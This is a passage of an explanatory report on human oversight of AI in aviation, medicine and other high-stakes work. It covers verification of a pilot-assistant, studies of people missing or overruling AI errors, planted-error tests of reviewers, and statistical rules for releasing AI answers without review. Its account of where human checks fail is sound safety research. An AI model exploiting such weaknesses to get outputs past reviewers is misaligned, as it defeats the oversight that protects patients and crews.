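The requirement on unreliable sensors would fail even with this contract. If the rule applies only in the safety range, the assistant would never use it in the published counterexample, where the error stays at levels 1 and 2. With a more serious error, the faulty sensor would remain active for up to five seconds, which also violates the requirement. The engineers would need to add that delay as a fourth permitted case and decide what should happen at the lower levels.

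A new analysis should also cover what happens if the pilot answers "disagree" just as the assistant switches, or if the replacement sensor becomes unreliable during the wait. A model checker is well suited to finding such sequences, but it takes tests with pilots, as with the 737 MAX, to establish whether five seconds is long enough for a pilot to read the alert, look at the map and decide.

### Learning when to warn

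The project also tried to reduce unwanted alerts. The extended assistant never warns about errors in the normal range and always warns about those in the safety range. For levels 1 and 2, it learns the pilot's preference for each sensor through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the assistant's choices by giving it a reward when the pilot accepts an alert and a penalty when the pilot rejects one.

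The researchers trained the AI assistant with a scripted pilot, a program that answers according to fixed preferences. They ran 50 trials and tracked how strongly the assistant came to prefer each rule (Neogi et al.). After about 35 trials, the value of the rule for giving an alert had settled near 1.70, and the value of the rule for not giving one near −1.60.

What these values mean for the pilot depends on how the assistant chooses between rules. One of the methods that the researchers tried was Boltzmann selection, which in its standard form gives

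P(alert) = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(n/T))

Here a is the value of alerting, n is the value of not alerting, and T is a "temperature" that controls how random the choice is. If the two rules compete in the same situation, the assistant would give the alert about 96% of the time with an invented temperature of 1, but about 66% of the time with a temperature of 5. Even when the values are stable, how often a pilot would get a warning also depends on the temperature.

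Neogi and colleagues call ending the assistant's training "more an art than a science". They judged that it had learned enough by watching the values level off, but they caution that the method is sensitive to the starting values and that other stopping rules could produce different alert thresholds. Two assistants trained on the same pilot's answers might therefore warn that pilot at different times, which makes it hard to write a specification for the trained system.

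The published results are also hard to reconcile with one another. Ganeriwala and colleagues list a pilot who wants GPS warnings at level 1 but not at the more serious level 2, yet they describe the scripted pilot as expecting a warning at level 2 and above. They list the pilot as wanting no IMU warnings at either level, but the assistant's score for warning about a low IMU error was 0.95. For lidar, they list the pilot as wanting warnings at both levels, but the corresponding score was −1.00. These figures may come from different runs, but as published they only weakly support the conclusion that the assistant learned what the pilot wanted.

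A real pilot would add another difficulty, because each answer has two effects. "Agree" permits the assistant to switch sensors, and it also teaches the assistant to give that kind of alert more often. A pilot might agree that GPS is slightly wrong and still not want to hear about it. During a busy approach, a pilot might reject alerts just to clear them and so teach the assistant to stop giving them. The harm is limited because the assistant always warns in the safety range, regardless of its training.

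More encouragingly, Neogi and colleagues report fewer false alarms in training when the assistant could learn separate preferences for different kinds of error and different phases of flight. That seems plausible for real pilots too, since an error that hardly matters in cruise could be serious near the ground.

### What the proofs cover

*A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* reports that the researchers proved each requirement again after adding the learning function. But the architecture model does not contain the learning algorithm. Its contracts cover the exchange of alerts and answers, and they specify the assistant's assessment of a sensor only in the normal and safety ranges. If the contracts leave levels 1 and 2 open, a proof based on them holds whatever the assistant learns there. This saves repeating the proof after each training session,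 but the proof would also hold for an assistant that had learned to give useless warnings.

The group has since worked on bringing more of the agent into the model checker. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's earlier framework, which automatically translates a Soar agent, including its reinforcement learning components, into nuXmv. Checking whether a trained agent's choices suit the pilot is a separate task from checking how it makes them, and still requires evidence from pilots.

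Neither the proofs nor the training used real pilots. In the AADL model's sensor scenario, the pilot can agree, disagree or, once AMASE adds the fault, not respond. The model doesn't represent why the pilot is silent, so it cannot distinguish a pilot who missed the alert from one who read it and is still thinking. Simulating the pilot with a cognitive architecture could separate these cases, if a model checker could handle the simulation.

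The 2026 paper shows that this is still far off. The researchers wrote three small models in both ACT-R and Soar. One chooses between eating and drinking, another recalls which person was in which place, and the third measures out water with two jugs. They translated the models into nuXmv's language by hand, which they found tedious and error-prone, and did not run the automated verification. They also left out learning and the randomness in ACT-R's memory retrieval. A simulated pilot would need that randomness to forget an alert on one flight and remember it on the next.

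## Do people catch the AI's mistakes?

The proofs about the AW609 assistant hold whether the pilot answers "agree" or "disagree", so they do not require the pilot to spot a wrong diagnosis. Many other safety arguments assume that a person will stop the errors that the software lets through. Researchers have tested that assumption by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and recording what they decide.

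### An AI that grew steadily less reliable

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated a diagnostic tool that breaks down during use. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians. Each listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds, saw them as graphs, and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand, so they controlled how often it was wrong.

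The recordings came in four blocks of ten, always in the same order. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong. The graphs in that block also came from different recordings than the sounds, which gave participants another sign of a malfunction.

| Block | AI's accuracy | AI's errors | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81.45% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 miss | Above the AI's, below unaided accuracy |
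| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 misses | Above the AI's, below unaided accuracy |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 misses | 58.33% |

A random half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Psychologists call answering first a cognitive forcing technique, because people have to think about the case before they can rely on the advice. It also let the researchers measure this group's unaided accuracy, which did not change significantly from block to block, so harder recordings or tiredness probably do not explain the decline.

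The participants sometimes rejected correct advice and sometimes accepted wrong advice. In the first block, they were wrong in 18.55% of cases while the AI was wrong in 10%, so at least 8.5% of their answers went against correct advice. In the last block, they gave the AI's wrong answer about 42% of the time.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice did not help. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, people who saw the advice first were right in 64.58% of cases, while those who answered first were right in only 52.08%, which is close to guessing. Anyone in the second group whose first answer was right then saw advice that contradicted it, and could end up wrong only by changing that answer. The two groups did not differ significantly over the whole experiment, so the result is better evidence that the technique failed here than that it does harm.

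After the experiment, six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 reported a decline. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. The group that judged first also became less confident in its unaided answers, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants questioned their own judgement instead of the AI's.

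These results are open to some doubt because the blocks always came in the same order and the last block combined two faults, wrong advice and mismatched graphs. Nobody can tell which fault did more damage.

### Following wrong advice and overruling right advice

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed that wrong advice could badly mislead specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews their experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

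| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the right rating less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Sánchez warns against applying these percentages to real screening, because clinical tools are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40 and no patient depended on the ratings in the study.

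*Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses the term "errors of commission" for cases in which people follow incorrect advice. People also make errors of omission, in which they miss something that the aid did not flag. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the median share they found fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors. The result still matters for design because a test in which people only accept or reject alerts would not expose errors of omission.

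The opposite mistake is to overrule advice that is right. A 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey examines why highly reliable decision support often leads to suboptimal performance. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on that paper and offers several explanations: the person responsible for a decision wants to contribute to it, people underestimate accurate systems even after seeing the statistics, and they tend to trust human judgement more than a machine's. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, reports that operators use diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful.

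Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (Hedges' g), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

Their successor study, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. In October 2026 it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because most of the experiments didn't measure the AI alone. The exact numbers may change, because results varied widely between experiments and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the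 agents' work. But the overall pattern has appeared in two almost entirely separate sets of studies.

AI support is an improvement on average for a clinician who would otherwise work unaided. But if the AI could do the job alone, average accuracy gives little reason to add a human reviewer. A reviewer may still be worth adding to catch the few errors that do the most harm, but that needs separate evidence.

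### Why errors get through

People who cannot tell right advice from wrong follow some wrong advice and reject some right advice. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, re-analysed data from 244 people who made judgements about art with an AI's help. Those who did better when the AI misled them tended to do worse when its advice was correct. Telling such people to trust the AI less would probably lead them to follow less wrong advice but reject more right advice. In signal detection terms, it would change their criterion without improving their sensitivity.

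The over-reliance called automation bias also occurs with human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that people trust human advice more. Perhaps both tendencies exist and their balance depends on the task.

A long run of good advice can create a habit of relying on the AI that becomes harmful when the AI fails. In a chess experiment that Liu re-analysed, the quality of one group's AI dropped from 80% to 20% after 20 of 30 trials. These participants chose a good move about 70% of the time in the ten trials before the drop, 21% in the next five, and 33% in the last five. The moves they proposed before seeing any advice showed no comparable decline. Although they adapted somewhat, only 8.3% of those whose earlier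 scores were high enough to analyse got back to 90% of their own baseline within the ten trials after the drop. An aid in daily use may give thousands of good answers before it fails, so its users would have had much longer to form the habit.

Rare errors are also hard to catch, because people adjust to what they usually see. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* describes an experiment in which participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Their answers became biased when mismatched pairs were less common. Similarly, an operator who almost never sees a real fault may come to expect none.

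It is not clear that time pressure makes people miss more of an AI's mistakes. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people under time pressure were more accurate with a simulated recognition system's help, but less accurate than the system alone. They missed its rare errors and overturned some of its correct decisions. Tighter limits did not make them accept more of the errors, although wrong advice reduced their accuracy under every limit. Time pressure therefore does not fully explain the missed errors, and giving reviewers more time may not be enough to prevent them.

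A reviewer also needs a way to tell when the AI is wrong. Suppose a scan-reading tool and a radiologist each miss 10% of brain bleeds. Together they miss 1% if their misses are unrelated, but 10% if they both miss the same faint bleeds, in which case the second check adds nothing. Multiplying the two rates in a safety argument is correct only if the misses are unrelated, but the tool and the radiologist may both depend on the same image.

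*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found a related mistake in how radiologists reason. Professional radiologists received AI predictions, contextual information that the AI lacked, or both. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own findings.

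People may also leave extra information unused. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of tests designed to expose a particular fault.

Finally, people may lose the skill they need for the review. Sánchez found one direct study of this in medicine. It followed 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland and compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after their centres introduced it. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Without a control group, the researchers could not rule out different patients or seasonal effects, and the study does not show whether the loss lasts.

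Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that oversight itself wears down the abilities it depends on. A common objection is that people will adapt, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the person must follow and authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but theirs is a position paper, and the colonoscopy result is too limited to settle the matter.

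### Do the usual remedies work?

*Trusting the Tool* cites earlier experiments showing that people rely less on wrong recommendations if they have to decide before seeing them. The heart-sound study is evidence against deciding first, and *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* suggests why the benefit may be limited. That paper's three experiments compared immediate advice with advice that came later, on request, or only when it contradicted the participant's answer. Delaying the advice could reduce over-reliance, but participants then made too little use of correct advice.

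Schlicker and colleagues note that asking for a first judgement may also help preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes extra time. The first judgement is a record of what the person thought before the AI influenced them, which is valuable for measurement even if the final decisions are no better.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance if they make verifying the AI's output easier than doing the task unaided, but otherwise they can increase it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more recommendations, whether right or wrong. Team accuracy was no better than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

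The two meta-analyses give different impressions of explanations largely because they use different baselines. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone. But *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which revisits the 2024 data, notes that explanations did not lead people and AI together to outperform the better of the two alone. Since Vaccaro and colleagues did not design the experiments they combined, other differences between the experiments might also account for the larger gains. For a designer, the most useful question is probably whether a person can check the explanation against the evidence, which is possible with a highlighted region on a scan but may not be with a fluent paragraph defending the diagnosis.

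Showing the AI's uncertainty could direct reviewers to the cases worth reviewing. The reviewer who raised the error rate from 5% to 5.35% caught half of the AI's errors but wrongly changed 3% of its correct answers. Suppose the AI marks 1,000 of 10,000 cases as uncertain, and 350 of its 500 errors are among them. If the reviewer checks only the marked cases, they correct 175 errors and introduce about 20. This leaves about 345 errors, or 3.4%, including 150 that nobody checks because the AI didn't mark them as uncertain.

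Experiments have been less encouraging than this arithmetic. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, some participants saw the AI's verdict on two faces and how similar it judged them to be. They relied on the AI more, but were not really better at detecting its wrong advice. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy did not help either. The 2024 data also give no sign that showing the AI's confidence is enough for a person and an AI together to beat whichever of them does better alone. In-Mind suggests showing confidence in categories such as "low" and "high", because people struggle to use percentages. That may make the display clearer, but it cannot help with errors that the AI makes with high confidence.

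An organisation can test reviewers by planting known errors in the AI's output and checking whether they catch them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this as direct evidence of declining judgement, and suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. *EduPanel* (2026) shows that such a test can overstate how much protection reviewers give if it measures only whether they agree with the AI. Experts reviewed the output of an AI that assesses teaching videos, and they agreed less with planted errors than with correct outputs. A randomly chosen error received a lower agreement score than a randomly chosen correct output 77% of the time, but the experts rarely revised their own ratings.

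Planting errors also makes errors more common, so reviewers may become more alert than in normal work. The extra alertness is welcome in a permanent programme, but it makes a short trial misleading. In medicine or aviation, someone must also ensure that a planted error the reviewer misses never reaches a patient or an aircraft. Mitchell and colleagues add that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure rather than do the job well.

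Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose AI suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unmodified suggestions. The course did not make them immune to the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course helped. Liu examined a tutorial for people solving logic problems. Participants who had misjudged their own performance became better at judging it, and their average error fell from 1.67 to 1.14. When the AI was wrong, however, the tutorial made almost no difference to their final answers. Practice on the specific errors a system makes, with feedback on each outcome, may help more than general warnings about AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever* argues for studying such feedback.

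### Where people add value

In large medical trials, doctors have done better with AI than without it. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, assigned more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it.

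Neither trial tested the AI alone, so they show that AI helped the doctors but not that the doctors improved on the AI. The task may have made it easier for doctors to work well with the AI, because the AI pointed to a place in an image and the doctor could look there and decide. Checking a complete diagnosis, by contrast, takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently failed to recognise many occasions when GPT-4's answer was better than their own, although the trial did not establish why.

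People who can question the AI seem to do better than those who only receive its verdict. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with an AI they could question. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. They also improved with a weak model that scored below the typical unaided person, and together they did better than either did alone. In a second dataset, where the AI gave one-way advice, people did not improve on the questions it got wrong.

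Dividing the work is another promising approach. *AutoAnalysis* found that pairs came closer to outperforming their better member in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven clinical studies and found that a pair can succeed despite automation bias if the person and the AI tend to err on different cases. It also describes a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it.

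*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three real scientific experiments that a person and several AI agents ran together. The person detected 12% of the specialist agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. Those shares are low, but the person sometimes caught errors that the agents had overlooked. The agents mostly checked code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. At one point the person noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, and the agents then traced the problem to how they were choosing what to measure.

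### From the laboratory to the workplace

Laboratory studies may exaggerate how often people miss an AI's mistakes. The AI in these studies is often simulated and has a far higher error rate than most deployed tools, and a wrong answer harms nobody. Participants in Schlicker and colleagues' study could not examine a patient or check vital signs. A physician with that information could have noticed a mistake that was undetectable from the sound alone.

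Other differences would make mistakes harder to catch in the workplace. Participants expect an experiment to have a purpose, and many probably suspect that the AI will err at some point. A clinician at the end of a long shift may have seen no serious error for months, and real malfunctions can be more subtle than an AI that is wrong ten times out of ten. Failure rates at work could therefore be higher than those in the laboratory.

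Some failures are invisible to any individual user, however attentive. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of life-threatening reactions to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Clinicians had encountered those alerts one patient at a time, which made the overall pattern hard to see. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should share the responsibility, since they can monitor a tool's results across many patients. Clinicians who are made solely responsible for detecting a gradual decline don't have the data to do it.

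### What a designer should measure

Before deployment, designers should test people and the AI together. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that researchers recommend including good, mediocre and poor AI performance in these tests. A single average is not enough because frequent small benefits can hide rare but catastrophic failures, as the same team explains in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*.

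Error detection is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that people correct in their final decision. Suspicion without correction, as seen among the *EduPanel* experts, does not count. Designers should report missed warnings separately from wrong ones, because the two need different checks. They also need to know how people would have done without the AI. In a trip-planning experiment that Liu re-analysed, the cases where the AI misled people were already hard. People were right in only 47.3% of them before they saw the AI's advice and 45.7% afterwards. Without the first figure, the second could be mistaken for a sign of severe automation bias.

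Wrongful overruling is the share of the AI's correct outputs that people change to something wrong. Campagner and colleagues offer a way to record both this and error detection by noting, for each case, whether the person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision were right. The eight possible patterns distinguish a decision that goes from right to wrong after bad advice from one where the person was wrong from the start and ignored good advice. Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight may count as successful if the person and AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Designers should choose between these criteria before the test, since the same results can meet one and fail the other.

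The less often an AI errs, the more cases it takes to measure how often people catch its errors. Estimating a detection rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 96 AI errors. That takes roughly 1,900 cases if the AI errs in 5% of them, and about 9,600 if it errs in 1%. Planting errors reduces the number of cases needed, but the estimate is valid only if people respond to planted errors as they would to real ones.

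Response time should run from when the problem could first be seen until the person's action takes effect. The measurements must include cases when nobody responds, because leaving them out makes the system look faster than it is. A safety argument also shouldn't rely on the average. The hazard-area example assumes that the operator answers an alert within 20 seconds. A team that averaged 12 seconds would still break that assumption if one answer in 20 took more than 20 seconds.

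The same records remain useful after deployment. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the AI's work becomes more complex. Either could mean that people have stopped checking, though reviews can also get shorter with practice. Comparing review times with the results on planted errors would help to distinguish practice from a lack of checking.

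## What can be guaranteed when the AI itself cannot be verified?

Reviewers miss some of an AI's errors, so developers would like proof that the AI makes few of them. They got part of the way with the AW609 assistant, because it followed written rules and they could state what it should do. A large learned model is much harder to verify, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set by training, and nobody has completely specified what the model should compute.

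The scan-reading tool should report a bleed exactly when the scan shows one, but nobody can write "shows a bleed" as a formula over pixel values. With such a formula, developers could program the tool directly instead of training it. Researchers can prove narrower properties of some networks, for example that a slight change in brightness never changes the answer, but a network with that property can still miss bleeds.

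*Correctness Learning* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decision support system as correct if it agrees with people on every input. Proving this would require a correct human answer for every possible input. Only some written policies are easier to check. *interwhen* (2026), a paper on checking language models, contrasts "always prefer option A by default", which a program can test, with "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction". Those two policies need interpreting first, as does "in a timely manner" in the dressing robot's requirements.

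Developers therefore build guarantees into the system around the model. They can check the model's outputs, restrict which ones are released without review, or restrict the choices the person sees.

### Checking each recommendation

A checker can test a model's answer without any information about how the model reached it. Suppose an AI proposes routes for uncrewed aircraft, and a checker rejects any route that crosses a marked hazard area or exceeds the battery's range. If the checker is correct and the operator sees only the routes that pass, no route on the screen breaks those rules, whichever model proposed it. Engineers then have to verify only the checker, which may be a few hundred lines long.

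Jin and colleagues formally checked schedules produced by learned models. In their first simulation, ten tasks shared three vehicles and five types of equipment, and each task had five operations in a fixed order. One model picked the next task and another assigned a vehicle. The researchers translated the finished schedule into a program, using a small language with commands for assigning a vehicle, carrying out an operation and releasing the vehicle. They used Coq, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to show that this program finishes and executes correctly. The proofs rely on separation logic, which let the researchers examine two tasks competing for one location without reasoning about the rest of the schedule.

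The proofs also reveal patterns. In one past schedule that the researchers considered good, one task had priority at the first shared location and another at the second. The researchers turned such priorities into rules and rewarded the model during training when its schedules followed them. Across four learning algorithms, completion times fell from 58–64 minutes to 57–59 minutes. But when the researchers lowered the learning rate, three of the four algorithms reached 56 or 57 minutes without the extra reward, and adding it saved at most one minute. The extra reward may mainly have made up for poor training settings.

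A proof about a finished schedule covers that schedule completely. The reward gives a much weaker guarantee, because it only makes a match with past schedules more likely, and a better schedule might need different priorities. The simulations also involved no human planners and ignored the vehicles' travel time, so a schedule could pass its proof and still be impossible on a real site. Jin and colleagues describe the Coq proofs as interactive, meaning that a person guides them. Checking every recommendation before a planner sees it would probably require more automation.

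*interwhen* automates much of the work of writing checkers. A language model drafts a formal specification from a written policy, then writes a checker in Lean, another language for machine-checked proofs, and a proof that the checker meets the specification. People still have to confirm that the specification matches the policy and that its rules do not conflict. As with the dressing robot, a valid formula can miss part of what the original sentence meant.

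When an answer is hard to check, developers can check the reasoning instead. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) does this for questions about computer programs by extracting a formal version of a language model's written steps and testing that version with verification tools. Developers often ask a second language model to judge the explanation instead, but the second model can also make things up. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) lists recent work that applies formal checks to damage reports on medical devices, conversations, and agents' intended actions.

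All these checks require a rule that someone can write down. A program can confirm that a radiology report mentions every region the tool highlighted, but it cannot confirm that a highlighted region is a bleed. Only statistical guarantees are available for errors like a wrongly identified bleed.

### Releasing an answer without review

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) develops a method for deciding which of an AI's answers can be released without human review. One model, the generator, writes an answer. Another, the verifier, gives it a score between 0 and 1 and some feedback, and the generator can then try again. A release rule sets the score an answer must reach and the number of attempts allowed. If no answer reaches that score within the allowed attempts, a human expert takes the case.

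A high score does not establish that an answer is right, and extra attempts can raise or lower the error rate among released answers. Even a well-calibrated confidence score may not identify the errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is calibrated, but no threshold on its confidence would separate its errors from its right answers.

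Cho and Sun therefore have experts review a sample of answers before deployment. The organisation chooses the highest error rate it will accept among released answers, α, and the highest probability it will accept of choosing a rule that exceeds this rate, δ. The method guarantees that

P(the chosen rule's error rate ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

This probability applies to the whole process of collecting reviews and choosing a rule, not to whether a particular answer is right. If many organisations followed the process with α = 5% and δ = 5%, at most about one in 20 would choose a rule that made too many errors. If no rule passes, the method sends every case to an expert, which meets the guarantee without automating anything.

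To test one rule, experts review R answers that the rule would release and find B errors. The p-value is the probability of finding so few errors if the true error rate were exactly α:

p = P(Binomial(R, α) ≤ B)

If the true error rate is α, the probability of finding no errors in R reviewed answers is (1 − α)^R. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, R must be large enough that 0.95^R is at most 0.05. Since 0.95^58 is 0.051 and 0.95^59 is 0.048, the organisation needs 59 reviewed answers with no errors.

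That number applies to a rule fixed in advance. An organisation that tests 20 rules and keeps whichever passes has 20 chances to get a pass by luck. If every rule had an error rate right at the limit and the tests were independent, the probability that at least one would pass could be as high as 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

Cho and Sun control this risk with a weighted version of Holm's correction, a standard method for testing several hypotheses. Before the reviews begin, each rule receives a share of a total weight of 1. The method then ranks the rules by p-value divided by weight, starting with the smallest, and approves the first one if

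p ≤ δ × (its weight) / (total weight of the rules not yet approved)

It continues down the list until a rule fails. With 20 equal weights, the first rule needs a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the second then needs at most 0.05/19. The correction remains valid when one review counts towards several rules. These are the numbers of reviewed answers needed under the rule being tested:

| Errors found | One rule fixed in advance | First approval among 20 equally weighted rules |
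|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 117 |
| 1 | 93 | 161 |
| 2 | 124 | 199 |

These are minimums, and a safe rule can easily fail to meet them. A rule with a true error rate of 1.2% has only a 49% chance of producing 59 answers in a row without an error, and a 24% chance of producing 117. An organisation should therefore plan for more reviews than the minimum, especially if it expects the true rate to be close to the limit. In one of Cho and Sun's simulations, workflows with error rates 5 percentage points below the limit needed 600 reviews to reach a target level of automation reliably, while those 1 point below needed 16,300. They also proved that no method can avoid this kind of growth, in which halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of reviews.

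### The test on financial questions

Cho and Sun tried the method on questions about company reports. For one question, the AI has to pick the right division and the year when its product sales were highest, then calculate the growth in its service sales that year. They used 7,495 questions for calibration and 1,000 for testing, with an error limit of 5% and a confidence level of 90%. The reviews came from the benchmark's answer key, which the researchers had corrected, not from experts at work.

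After ten attempts, 11.35% of the AI's answers to the calibration questions were still wrong, so releasing them all would have broken the limit. Cho and Sun also tested a shortcut that needs no human reviews and releases an answer after several high verifier scores in a row. With required scores of 0.90 or 0.95, it released answers to between 77% and 87% of the test questions, but between 5.7% and 8.2% of those answers were wrong.

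With the calibrated method, the average share of questions released rose from 2.50% after 1,000 reviews to 24.17% after 5,000, while errors among released answers stayed near 1.20%. The averages cover 30 repetitions, and the share rose because more repetitions approved the same rule, not because the AI gradually took on more work. That rule required a perfect score within ten attempts and released 25% of the test questions. After 1,000 reviews, three repetitions approved it and the other 27 sent every question to an expert. After 5,000, 29 repetitions approved it, so the two averages are 3/30 and 29/30 of 25%.

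The error rate was steady for the same reason. The rule releases the same 250 test answers each time, and three of them are wrong. The rate is imprecise because it is based on three errors, but it is well below 5%.

The slow start came from a shortage of reviews of answers with a perfect score. The experiment compared 30 rules, which combined three required scores with one to ten attempts, and divided the reviews at random among the three scores. Perfect scores were much rarer than the others, so probably no more than about 130 of the first 1,000 reviews concerned answers with a perfect score. With the weight that Cho and Sun gave it, the rule needed 88 such reviews without an error to be the first approved, or 128 with one error. With two errors, it would have needed more than 1,000 reviews were likely to supply.

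On a harder subset of 1,676 questions, 800 reviews were never enough to approve a rule at the 5% limit, although only 1.48% of the strictest rule's answers to the calibration questions were wrong. With a 10% limit, it was approved in 22 of 30 repetitions.

The guarantee covers the average over all released answers, so errors can still cluster. If one released answer in ten concerns an unusual kind of case, half of those answers could be wrong while the overall error rate is 5%. An organisation that worries about such cases needs to test them separately, with at least 59 reviews. It also has to accept that nobody checks the released answers, which may be reasonable for questions about sales figures but much less so for brain scans.

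### Narrowing the person's choices

Developers can also leave every decision to a person but shorten the list of options. For a diagnosis, they can use a prediction set, a list that contains the right answer with a stated probability. Suppose a tool assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis. Engineers run it on 99 past cases, record the probability it assigned to the correct diagnosis in each case, and rank these probabilities from highest to lowest. They use the 90th as a cut-off. For a new case, the tool lists every diagnosis with at least that probability. If the new case comes from the same population as the old ones, the list includes the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time. This technique, called conformal prediction, does not guarantee that the doctor will choose correctly from the list.

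Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, cite earlier work in which people who chose from such sets did better than either the people or the AI alone. They extended the idea to a series of decisions, where each choice affects the next situation. An AI agent gives every possible action a value, scaled from 0 to 1, and the system offers the person each action for which

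value + small random boost ≥ highest value − ε

When ε is 1, the person can choose any action. When ε is 0, the list nearly always contains only the AI's top-ranked action. The person decides alone at one end of the scale and the AI in effect decides alone at the other, so the best value of ε must do at least as well on average as either. To find that value, the researchers use a search algorithm that can test the middle of a range and discard the whole range if the result is poor. This works because the random boost ensures that similar values of ε give similar average results.

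In a test of the system, 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a wildfire game. Fire spreads at random between neighbouring tiles on a 100-tile map, and the player puts out one burning tile per turn. With ε around 0.1, players using the system earned an average reward 29.65% higher than unaided players and 2.31% higher than the AI alone.

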